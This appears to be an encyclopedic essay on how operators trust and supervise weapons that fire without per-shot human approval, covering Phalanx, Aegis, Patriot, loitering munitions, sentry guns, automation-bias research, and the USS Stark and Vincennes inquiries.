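# Operator trust in weapons that fire without approval for each engagement

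## What automated engagement systems do and what trusting them means

An automated engagement system is a weapon that can select targets and fire at them without a person approving each shot, once its crew has switched it to the right mode. Nearly all such systems in service defend ships, bases and vehicles against missiles, aircraft, rockets and shells, which may arrive too fast or in numbers too large for a crew to deal with one at a time. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing such defences. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, report that at least 89 militaries have some type of air-defence system.

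The crew of an automated engagement system has to judge, sometimes within seconds, whether to let it act. They may shoot down a friendly or civilian aircraft if they rely on the system where it errs, or let a missile through if they refuse to use it where it works. Both mistakes concern trust, and the role of trust depends on which tasks the system performs and which people perform.

### One engagement, step by step

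An engagement is one attack on one target, from the decision to fire through checking the result. Much of what determines the outcome happens earlier, so the full sequence has six steps: detect, track, identify, decide, fire and assess.

Detection begins when a radar or infrared sensor picks up a signal and a computer separates it from waves, weather and other clutter. People switch on and adjust the sensor but seldom take part after that. The computer then joins successive signals into a track, a running record of one detected object's position, speed, height and assigned identity. The crew works from tracks and almost never from raw signals. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes a further filter on Aegis, the combat system of many American warships. Crews can activate a rule that deletes probable false tracks from the display, and operators cannot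 question the deleted tracks because they never see them.

Identification means giving an object a label such as friend, unknown or hostile. The evidence is indirect: the object's location, speed and electronic signals, and whether it answers identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio question-and-answer system that aircraft use to show they are friendly. A person can weigh this evidence and assign the label, or the computer can do so by rule. Either can get it wrong, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will fail to reply, just as an enemy would. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warned crews that IFF equipment might malfunction, but still told them to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it had not replied correctly.

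The next step is deciding whether to fire, at which track, with which weapon and in what order. People's role varies more between systems and modes at this step than at any other. Every system automates much of the firing itself, with computers timing the launch, aiming the gun or steering the missile even when a person has pressed the button. In the last step, a person or a machine assesses whether the target is destroyed, which determines whether to shoot again.

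A person can therefore take part in identification, the decision to fire, firing and assessment, or in none of them. Taking part only in the decision gives less control than it may appear to, because the person approving a shot relies on a track and a label that the machine has usually produced.

### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that ships use as a last defence against missiles and aircraft that have got past their other defences. The U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021) lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among the functions that Phalanx performs by itself. The Navy first deployed it in 1980. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a 1,550-round magazine, so it can empty a full magazine in about 21 seconds. The current version has a camera and control stations that let operators track and identify a target by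 sight before the gun engages it, according to *Last line of defense*, a web page by the manufacturer, RTX. The U.S. Army uses Phalanx on land against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

Aegis works at much longer range. It links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, tracks aircraft and missiles, and guides the ship's Standard Missiles to them. Its crew controls the degree of automation through doctrine statements, which are preset rules for how the system treats tracks with given properties. Under one setting, the system points out a threatening track and a sailor has to fire. Under another, called Auto-Special, it fires at any track that meets the set parameters unless someone halts it. Several sailors normally work to identify a single track, and they can do this by hand even when an automatic mode is on.

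Patriot is the U.S. Army's ground-based missile system against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it ranks the threats and an operator engages them. In automatic mode, it fires by itself unless an operator stops it. Kahn and colleagues find that Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have very similar functions but that the two services approached them quite differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default, while Navy training leaned towards human decisions. John Hawley, who has worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS, that he is less optimistic than he once was that such automation can be used safely.

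### In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the weapon fires. For example, a fighter pilot may launch a homing missile at an aircraft beyond visual range. The missile steers itself and the pilot may be unable to recall it, but the pilot has chosen that aircraft or group of aircraft. Scharre and Horowitz point out that the pilot cannot see the target, even in an image, and relies on what a computer reports from radar, IFF and other data. So a person can be fully in the loop and still depend on automation for nearly everything they know about the target.

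An operator-supervised system fires by itself, using criteria people wrote beforehand, while a person watches and can stop it. This arrangement is also called "human on the loop". Patriot works this way in its automatic mode.

With a human out of the loop, the system fires by itself and no one can stop it. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into one it finds. Whoever launches it knows the class of target and the area, but not which radar it will hit. Such weapons were rare when Scharre and Horowitz surveyed the field, and Harpy was the only operational loitering munition of this kind they could find.

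The three degrees describe what the operator can do and have little to do with how sophisticated the machine is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) makes this point about the official U.S. categories. A landmine, for example, is very simple but has no human in the loop once someone has armed it. The degree also depends on the function and mode in use, so a Patriot battery with the same crew can have a human in the loop one minute and be operator-supervised the next.

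### Why crews gave up approving each shot

The case for automatic firing rests on time, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the problem. A radar on a ship cannot detect a low-flying missile until the missile rises above the horizon. Radio waves bend slightly towards the ground, roughly as if the earth's radius were a third larger than it is. With that correction, the distance in kilometres at which a radar can first detect a target is about

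4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in metres.

For a radar 20 metres above the water and a missile 5 metres above the water, this gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 90 seconds. The table gives the time to impact for this missile and for two faster ones, assuming level flight at constant speed straight towards the ship.

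| Distance from the ship | 300 m/s | 600 m/s | 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 km (horizon) | about 90 s | about 46 s | about 31 s |
| 10 km | 33 s | 17 s | 11 s |
| 5 km | 17 s | 8 s | 6 s |
| 1.5 km | 5 s | 2.5 s | 1.7 s |

Ninety seconds is enough for a trained crew to approve one shot at one missile, and navies have kept modes in which people approve engagements. But the crew may have less time than that, because the radar may not pick the missile out of the clutter until well after it has crossed the horizon. The missile comes 300 metres closer every second the crew deliberates. The interceptor also needs time to reach it, and a second may be needed if the first misses. If six missiles appear together and one officer needs 15 seconds to consider and approve each engagement, the approvals take the full 90 seconds, and the last comes as the missiles arrive. Doubling the height of the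 radar to 40 metres adds only about 25 seconds.

A gun like Phalanx leaves no time for a person to approve each engagement. A missile 1.5 kilometres away is 5 seconds from the ship, and in that time somebody would have to notice a prompt, understand it and respond early enough for the gun to hit. A person can usefully give approval only beforehand, by switching on the automatic mode. The ballistic missiles that Patriot defends against come from above, so the sea horizon does not hide them, but they are very fast. The Army's 2002 guidance warned crews that they had very limited time for engagement decisions against these missiles.

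Supervision is meant to compensate for the lack of approval for each engagement. How well it does so depends on the veto window, the time between the system announcing an engagement and the last moment a person can stop it. The advocacy group ARI's *minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* puts this window in the low single digits of seconds for systems such as Aegis and Patriot. That is a rough estimate from a policy essay, though it fits the table. Scharre and Horowitz, who regard these defences as essential, concede that a supervisor may be unable to prevent a first wrong engagement and may only be able to stop the system from continuing. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that operators of a supervised weapon be able to intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is a looser requirement than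 being able to stop every wrong engagement.

Researchers disagree about whether this still amounts to human control. Bode and Watts, who studied 28 air-defence systems and want a treaty on autonomous weapons, argue that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, and that the speed and complexity of the task have in some situations made their control meaningless. Scharre and Horowitz emphasise the limits around the weapon: people write the firing criteria, the systems shoot at objects such as missiles and aircraft, and the crew sits close enough to cut the power if the software fails. The two sides differ over which moment of control matters. Bode and Watts focus on the single targeting decision, and the short times in the table support their view of it. Limits set in advance can restrain a weapon even when its operator has no time to think, but only in situations that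 the people who set them foresaw.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is the operator's belief that the system will do its job in an uncertain and dangerous situation. Reliance is letting the system act or following its output, whatever the operator believes. In *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work builds on, Lee and See say that beliefs about a machine form an attitude towards it, which they call trust. This attitude shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all make the operator's behaviour differ from that attitude.

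Operators' reliance on an automatic mode does not always match their trust in it. A supervisor on a ship might hardly trust the automatic mode after watching it mislabel tracks all week, but still let the gun fire at a missile 1.5 kilometres away because stopping it would leave the ship undefended. A Patriot operator might be convinced that the automatic mode outperforms any human, but be barred from relying on it because the unit is under orders to engage by hand, or under weapons hold, the strictest setting of the weapons control status (the standing order on when a unit may fire). An observer who judged trust by how often each crew used the automatic mode would rank the two crews in the wrong order.

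Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's real performance in the conditions at hand. The same system may perform well against missiles over open sea but badly near a busy civilian air route. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust responds to differences in capability. It is poor if a system's share of correct identifications falls from 95 to 60 per cent and the operator's confidence hardly changes. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole machine. Trust lacks specificity when an operator trusts Patriot against aircraft because it did well against ballistic missiles.

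Over-trust is trust beyond what the system can do, and it leads operators to rely on the system where it is unreliable. Under-trust is trust that falls short of what the system can do, and it leads them to refuse to use it where it is reliable. The human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley named these behaviours misuse and disuse. Both also occur outside the military. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in while a faulty navigation system took them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

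Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue, or the absence of one, over other available evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a crew overlooks an incoming missile because no alarm sounded. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction despite better evidence, as when a crew fires at an airliner that the computer has labelled hostile.

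In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that an automated aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students did a computer task modelled on flying, in which they kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the hundred events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without one missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

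The students did not think highly of the aid. Asked afterwards, they guessed that it had alerted them to about 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They had still followed it over instruments that they knew to be accurate, although being misled may have lowered their guesses. The aid did help somewhat, as students who had it answered about 89 per cent of events correctly, compared with 84 per cent for those without it. The participants were undergraduates using a joystick, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a missile crew. But the experiment does resemble a ship's operations room in that the students had a demanding manual task to do at the same time. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention.

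When people place their trust in a system also depends on who fires. When a system fires by itself at the wrong target, the people who wrote its rules and switched on the automatic mode trusted it beforehand, possibly hours earlier, and the supervisor had seconds to withdraw that trust. When a crew fires because the system misidentified a target, someone trusted the label on the screen when approving the shot. A crew can also misread correct information. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but the crew reported a descending military one. These failures need different remedies. In some of the Patriot's friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track, so requiring a person to approve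 every shot would not have prevented them.

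## How navies and armies adopted automatic firing

Automatic fire control is older than Phalanx, Aegis or Patriot. Bell Laboratories and MIT's Radiation Laboratory invented the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, such systems still work in fundamentally the same way. Better radars and computers therefore only partly explain when navies and armies stopped approving each shot. Most of these decisions came after a weapon appeared that existing defences could not stop in time or in sufficient numbers.

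### Anti-ship missiles and Phalanx

On 21 October 1967, a few months after the Six-Day War, two Egyptian missile boats fired three Soviet-designed Styx missiles and sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat off Port Said. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes other navies' reaction as panic. These navies had designed their air defences against crewed aircraft, but the Styx was small, fast and low-flying, and a small country could afford it.

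The U.S. Navy worked on both a short-range missile and a gun. General Dynamics built the gun by automating an Army anti-aircraft weapon, and the Navy put a prototype on the USS King in 1973. In another trial, testers fired several kinds of missile at a retired destroyer carrying the gun, and the gun shot them all down. In 1977 it picked out small missile-like targets against nearby islands despite heavy jamming. Production began in 1978. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* reports first orders of 23 guns for the Navy and 14 for foreign buyers. The carrier USS Coral Sea received the first production guns in 1980.

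The Navy gave Phalanx the whole sequence from search to ceasefire, which separate systems had usually performed. Phalanx replaces the crew's judgement with three simple tests: whether an object is coming closer, whether it could hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum that the operator can adjust. It ignores IFF replies, so it treats a friendly aircraft that meets all three tests as a threat. The search radar picks up an object at about 10 nautical miles, the fire-control radar locks on at about 5, and the gun opens fire at about 2. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the distance between lock-on and opening fire in less than 20 seconds.

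Exocet missiles hit several British ships in the Falklands War of 1982, raising new doubts about ship defences. In November 1983 the Navy mounted a Phalanx on another retired destroyer. It tested the gun for a year against targets that included missiles with live warheads, and used the results to design the next version. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz listed 25 navies that used the Phalanx. Crews did not always have the gun switched on. The USS Stark's, for example, was in standby when two Exocets hit the ship in 1987.

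### Mass attack and Aegis

Phalanx can process up to six threats, but it fires at them one after another. The U.S. Navy expected Soviet bombers to launch many missiles at once. Older ship defences would have failed against such an attack, according to Defense Media Network, because their missiles homed in on radar energy reflected from the target. A device called a director had to keep its beam on the target from launch to explosion, so a ship with two directors could attack only two targets at once, however quickly its crew made decisions. The ship's layout limited how many directors it could carry.

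Aegis removed much of this limit with a radar that searches, tracks and supports missile guidance at the same time. The Navy named the programme in 1969, tried the system on a test ship from 1973 and took it into service on the cruiser USS Ticonderoga in 1983. That year the ship helped control thousands of high-risk air intercepts off Lebanon, according to NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ship systems. Once a ship could attack many targets at once, the time its officers needed to approve each attack mattered much more.

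The Navy automated detection and tracking throughout but was more cautious about firing. NAVSEA describes a sequence in which operators still select the weapon. SIPRI reports that crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defending the ship against anti-ship cruise missiles, although Aegis can also carry out offensive missions. Aegis still spread, and *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense*, a page by the Washington think tank CSIS, counts 83 American warships with the system as of 2025.

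### Patriot's change of target

Patriot's automatic mode is older than the task people now use to justify it. The Army developed Patriot to shoot down high-performance aircraft, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Patriot Air Defense System* records, and activated the first battalion in May 1982. The Army's 1987 manual, *FM 44-15-1*, calls it the first fully automated, software-driven American air-defence weapon of its kind. Patriot already had both engagement modes, and crews could also set identification to automatic or manual. A battalion had up to 192 missiles ready to fire because, according to the manual, it needed to counter large numbers of attacking aircraft. The Army had therefore accepted automatic fire at piloted aircraft.

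The Army later adapted Patriot to intercept ballistic missiles, largely through new software. It made the first changes in 1986, shot down a Lance missile in a test that September and deployed the new version in July 1988, according to CSIS. A second upgrade changed the Patriot missile's fuze, warhead and guidance. In early 1991 Iraq reportedly fired 81 modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot crews engaged most of them.

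Defending against ballistic missiles gave the Army a much stronger reason to use the automatic mode it already had. A ballistic missile leaves operators less time to respond than an aircraft does, and it has no crew who could be killed by mistake. But the same system still defended against aircraft, so the Army could easily extend the argument for automatic fire to them, even though it was weaker there. By 2002, according to the Army guidance described earlier, automatic mode was the default.

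### Rockets, mortars and anti-tank missiles

In the summer of 2005 the U.S. Army sent a land version of Phalanx, called C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), to Iraq to protect bases from rockets and mortar rounds. Rounds that miss at sea fall into the water, but on land they could hit the people the gun is protecting. The Army therefore replaced the Navy's solid metal rounds with explosive ones that destroy themselves in the air. SIPRI notes that the land version engages only incoming projectiles, while the naval gun can also fire at boats, and suggests this is because the danger of hitting the wrong thing is greater on land.

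By 2008 more than 30 of these guns protected bases in the region. A spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, claimed that the guns had defeated 105 attacks. This figure is hard to judge without the number of attacks that got through. NavWeaps, which reports the figure, doesn't specify whether a soldier approved each burst.

People in armoured vehicles have even less time to react. An active protection system detects an anti-tank missile or rocket approaching the vehicle and fires rockets or a blast of pellets at it. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the attacker launched it from at least 400 metres away, according to a congressional report that SIPRI cites. One that reacts in half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from within 10 metres. All 17 models that SIPRI examined, the oldest from 1978, can carry out the whole engagement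 by themselves. People inside the vehicle can switch the system off, but in practice they have no time to approve or veto individual shots.

Israel used one such system, Trophy, on its Merkava tanks in Gaza in 2014. It reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles than in Lebanon in 2006, and Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties. The wars and opponents differed, so Trophy may account for only part of the improvement. Other armies hesitated longer. Six of the 17 models never found a buyer or entered service. The United States pioneered the technology but had not fielded it by 2017, partly because explosions beside a vehicle could kill civilians or its own infantry. By then it was speeding up its purchases, probably in response to the spread of anti-tank missiles to more armed groups and to Russian activity in Eastern Europe.

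### What made automatic firing acceptable

Armed forces have used these defences narrowly, which probably made them easier to accept. Scharre and Horowitz emphasise that the systems fire at objects rather than people and that the crew is close enough to shut them down by hand. Those objects can have people on board, since Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot can all fire at aircraft. But their most urgent targets are missiles, which have nobody on board to be killed if one is destroyed by mistake.

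Short range and a small defended area limit the harm in a different way. Phalanx's rounds are effective to about 1.5 kilometres, and a gun restricted to objects heading for its own ship will not fire at most of what passes. Being at sea also limits the harm. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, by CNA, a research organisation that advises the U.S. Navy, recommends starting any experiments with autonomous weapons in ship self-defence and under water, where few bystanders are at risk. Patriot is less limited in this way because it covers a much larger area, which civilian aircraft may also use.

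Crews also turned to automatic fire mainly in emergencies, when requiring approval could leave them defenceless. Even critics of autonomous weapons take this into account. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, concedes in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart, Goalkeeper, raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer weapons. ARI wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, but would exempt defences that have to react faster.

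Phalanx met all these conditions at once, so its history cannot show which mattered most. Harpy and the sentry guns are more informative because they meet only some of them.

| System | Main targets | Area covered | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Missiles, aircraft | One ship | Stop it, if there is time |
| Patriot, automatic mode | Ballistic missiles, aircraft | A city, base or force | Stop it, if there is time |
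| Trophy | Anti-tank missiles and rockets | One vehicle | Switch it off, but not judge each shot |
| Harpy | Radars | A wide search area | Nothing after launch |
| Super aEgis II | People | Ground within about 3 km | Approve each shot, in the mode buyers reportedly use |

### Harpy and the weapons that hunt

Harpy grew out of the need to attack radars whose positions were unknown. In its 1982 war in Lebanon, Israel destroyed enemy air defences with decoy drones and radar-homing missiles, but such missiles work only if someone already knows roughly where the radar is. Scharre and Horowitz compare Harpy with HARM, an American radar-homing missile that flies for about four and a half minutes. Harpy can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours, which gives it time to search for a radar after launch. Its users let it choose the individual target and gave up any chance to reconsider.

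Harpy therefore meets almost none of the conditions that made Phalanx easier to accept. It is an offensive weapon that covers a wide area, operates without supervision and can be used when there is no emergency. Israel still sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China. Like Phalanx, it targets objects, in this case radars, whose signals can distinguish them from other things in the area. This protects people less than it might seem, because the people who operate a radar may be standing beside it.

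Other countries were less willing to accept such weapons. SIPRI records that Germany, Britain and the United States all began developing loitering munitions that would choose their own targets, then cancelled them. Cost and technical trouble contributed, but so did the controversy over automatic targeting. The U.S. Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon that it could not control at all times. Even so, the U.S. Navy had a Tomahawk missile in the 1980s that searched for ships, and withdrew it in the 1990s. Britain has the Brimstone missile, which can search an assigned area for armoured vehicles and reject the radar images of buses and cars. Its operator has to judge beforehand whether civilians or friendly troops are in that area.

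By 2017 SIPRI had identified four loitering munitions in service that could find and attack targets on their own, all of them Israeli. The three newer ones, Harop, Harpy NG and Orbiter 1K, also had a mode with a human in the loop, and their makers or users seem to have reserved the fully automatic mode for attacks on air defences. When Azerbaijan used Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, operators reportedly kept control. The six targets they hit included a bus full of volunteers, so human control did not limit the weapon to radars and other equipment.

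### Sentry guns

Unlike Harpy, sentry guns stay in one place, guard a small area, fire over short distances and target people. South Korea developed the SGR-A1 and the Super aEgis II for its border with North Korea, and Israel placed Sentry Tech guns along the edge of Gaza. These guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement and cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

The SGR-A1 reportedly alerts an operator, who takes control, issues a warning and decides whether to fire. Scharre and Horowitz found that sources disagreed about this, and some reported that the gun had an automatic mode. The original design of the Super aEgis II, completed in 2010, is less in doubt. Its maker, DODAAM, intended it to detect, warn and shoot by itself. Prospective buyers reportedly worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then added a mode in which an operator enters a password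 to unlock the gun and gives the command to shoot. It kept two automatic modes, one supervised and one unsupervised. Its customers include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. DODAAM says every user had chosen the mode that requires approval, though the automatic modes remained available to them.

The comparison suggests that the kind of target mattered more to buyers than distance or the size of the defended area. Another possible explanation is that buyers kept human approval where it was easy to get in time and gave it up where it was hard. A person walking towards a gun from 3 kilometres away needs more than half an hour to reach it, so there is plenty of time to ask an operator for approval. Harpy, however, may be hundreds of kilometres from its user when it finds a radar. The two explanations are hard to separate because no widely sold weapon has targeted people under the time pressure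 that a ship faces from a missile.

### How far these systems have spread

The count of at least 30 countries dates from 2015 and covers only supervised defences against attacks with very short warning. In 2017, SIPRI found automatic air-defence systems in at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type.

SIPRI used a broader class, which includes the Soviet S-75, a missile system introduced in 1957, so the two counts do not show that the number of countries tripled in two years. SIPRI's figure is the better guide to how many countries have automated air defence, while the lower figure comes closer to how many can let such a system fire under supervision. Neither measures how often crews use the automatic mode. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) describes production spreading from a few leaders, chiefly the United States, Western Europe, South Korea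 and Israel, to companies in China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe.

### From the Red Sea to a new American command

*The U.S. Navy's Last Line of Defense*, a post on the blog of the retailer GunMag Warehouse, reports that on 30 January 2024 a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx destroyed it. At 300 metres per second, the missile would have been about 5 seconds from the ship. That makes automatic fire likely, but it does not establish which mode the gun was in or whether a sailor had approved the engagement a few seconds earlier. The conditions were almost exactly those of the 1970s, with one ship having almost no time to stop one missile.

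The war in Ukraine has brought drones in far greater numbers. *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites an estimate that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. The estimate shows how much drones matter, but not how many of them choose their own targets. The gun turrets and interceptor drones that defend against them would meet most of the older conditions, since their targets carry nobody and a turret protects a small area. But a turret that finds and follows a drone automatically may still wait for a soldier to approve the shot, and its maker could call it "autonomous" whether or not it needs that approval.

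A Swedish demonstration in January 2026 went further from those conditions. A small drone from BAE Systems Bofors' ALMA programme flew over a snow-covered test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems made the selection. People had set the mission's limits and pressed the button to start it. A pilot stayed connected to the drone throughout but did not intervene.

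Because a pilot could take over, the flight was closer to operator-supervised than to out of the loop. The radio link worked throughout, so the flight did not test the main claim for such a drone, that it can carry on when an enemy jams the link. BAE's own release about the event does not mention the strike, and one success on a range is not enough to establish an error rate. ARI points out that engineers can trace why a rule-based system such as Aegis or Patriot responded as it did, whereas a trained model can fail unpredictably in conditions unlike those of its training. Phalanx needs only a track's course and speed to apply its rules, while the ALMA drone had to recognise a vehicle and judge its value.

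On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to supply drones and robotic systems at scale to all the armed services. A team called Project Agincourt is setting it up. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that the team's instructions of 30 November call for a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and a first working capability by 1 October 2027. The new command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

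Vincent quotes a mission to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". An unmanned weapon can have a remote pilot who approves every attack, so the size of the programme does not show how much firing it will automate. Neither the quoted mission nor the reported deadlines specify who would have to approve a shot.

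## Accidents and missed defences, and what investigators found

Whether a person must approve each shot explains less of the accident record than one might expect. Automatic firing accounts for only a few cases. In most of the best-documented accidents with Aegis and Patriot, a person decided to fire. The crew of the USS Stark, which lost 37 sailors, did not fire at all.

Official inquiries are the best evidence on these cases. Investigators can often establish what data the computer had from its recordings, but they have to rely on interviews for what the crew believed, and the people they interview may face punishment. The service that owns the weapon also usually runs the inquiry.

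### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the central Persian Gulf, and both hit. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the formal inquiry. The U.S. Navy (2018) released the inquiry's file with nearly all the opinions blacked out, but left in a detailed sequence of events.

The crew had ample warning. An American radar aircraft was tracking the Mirage, and another warship, the USS Coontz, kept reporting it by radio. At about 8.15 p.m. Stark's captain, Glenn Brindel, told the tactical action officer, who directs the fighting when the captain is elsewhere, to watch it closely. Stark's own radar detected the Mirage at about 9.01.

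| Time (p.m.) | Iraqi fighter | USS Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 9.03 | 43 nautical miles away | An operator asks to radio a warning, and the tactical action officer tells him to wait |
| 9.05 | Turns towards the ship at 32.5 nautical miles | Nobody in the operations room notices |
| 9.07 | Fires the first missile | The officer notices the turn, sends for the captain and orders a warning |
| 9.08 | Fires the second missile | An operator radios two warnings, and a sailor arms the decoy launchers |
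| 9.09 | About 10 nautical miles away | A fire-control radar locks on to the fighter, and both missiles hit |

The officers on watch expected the fighter to fly past and were preparing to collect data for a routine report on it. They had been briefed that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The captain believed he had set the ship's readiness at "condition III yellow", but the officers believed it was "condition III white". The executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, came in on other business about five minutes before the attack and did not ask what was happening.

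The Stark's Phalanx gun was in standby throughout the attack, according to the U.S. Navy file. Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 8.50 with a senior technician's permission, but neither of them told the tactical action officer. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, however, the crew put the gun into standby at about 9.08. In both accounts, it could not fire by itself when the missiles arrived.

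Brindel told reporters that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. The worry was sensible, because Phalanx ignores IFF replies. But it justified only manual mode, which needs an operator at the console. The gun was in standby and its operator was gone, so the ship had neither automatic defence nor a person at the console to decide when to fire.

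Switching to automatic might not have saved the ship either. The missiles came from about 30 degrees to the left of the bow, and the crew never turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire. Phalanx had also been failing one of its self-tests intermittently because of a badly connected wire. The crew had not fired it since 22 March, partly because they wrongly thought they needed an approved gunnery area. Sharp still concluded that the ship's combat system could have defended it "if properly employed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. Employing it properly would have meant turning the ship, manning the consoles and testing the gun regularly, as well as choosing a mode.

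A Navy review recommended courts-martial for Brindel and the tactical action officer. The Navy reprimanded them instead, and both left the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. A separate panel recommended better firefighting equipment for future ships. The most far-reaching change was to the rules of engagement, which set out when a commander may use force. The new version stressed that captains did not have to wait to be fired on. The United States also warned pilots in the Gulf that they could be at risk if their aircraft failed to identify themselves. These changes were a response to a crew that had waited too long, but they also increased the risk that later crews would fire too soon.

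### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing some 290 people. Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the event from the ship's Aegis recordings. Aegis had tracked the airliner accurately as it climbed steadily from take-off, stayed inside its air corridor and sent a civilian IFF code throughout.

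The crew were already in a gun battle with Iranian boats. One of the ship's two guns had jammed. The ship was turning sharply at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and the turns were throwing books and loose equipment around the operations room. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airfield that it shared with the Iranian air force, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. It then flew almost straight towards the ship. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire.

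The crew made two errors about the aircraft, the first of which concerned its identity. IFF equipment works in several modes, and an operator briefly received a Mode II reply with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could send Mode II, so the reply probably came from somewhere else. The operator's console picked up replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the target moved, and he had set it to the area around Bandar Abbas. The weather that day also carried radio signals unusually far along the surface, so the reply he attributed to the airliner could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis's own queries received only the civilian code, but the label "F-14" spread through the operations room. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned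 the label.

The second error concerned altitude. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 nautical miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, though his display would have shown it climbing. Three others on watch supported him, but they may not have reached that conclusion independently. The ship's air-defence officer passed the reports to the captain without checking his own console, and later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

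A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist examined why the petty officer's reports contradicted his display. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone convinced of a story misperceives or rejects information that does not fit it. The crew's recent experience may have made such a story more convincing. In the month before the accident, American ships in the Gulf had radioed 150 challenges to aircraft, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single regional control centre in one week that July, so the aircraft that crews challenged were a very unrepresentative sample of the traffic.

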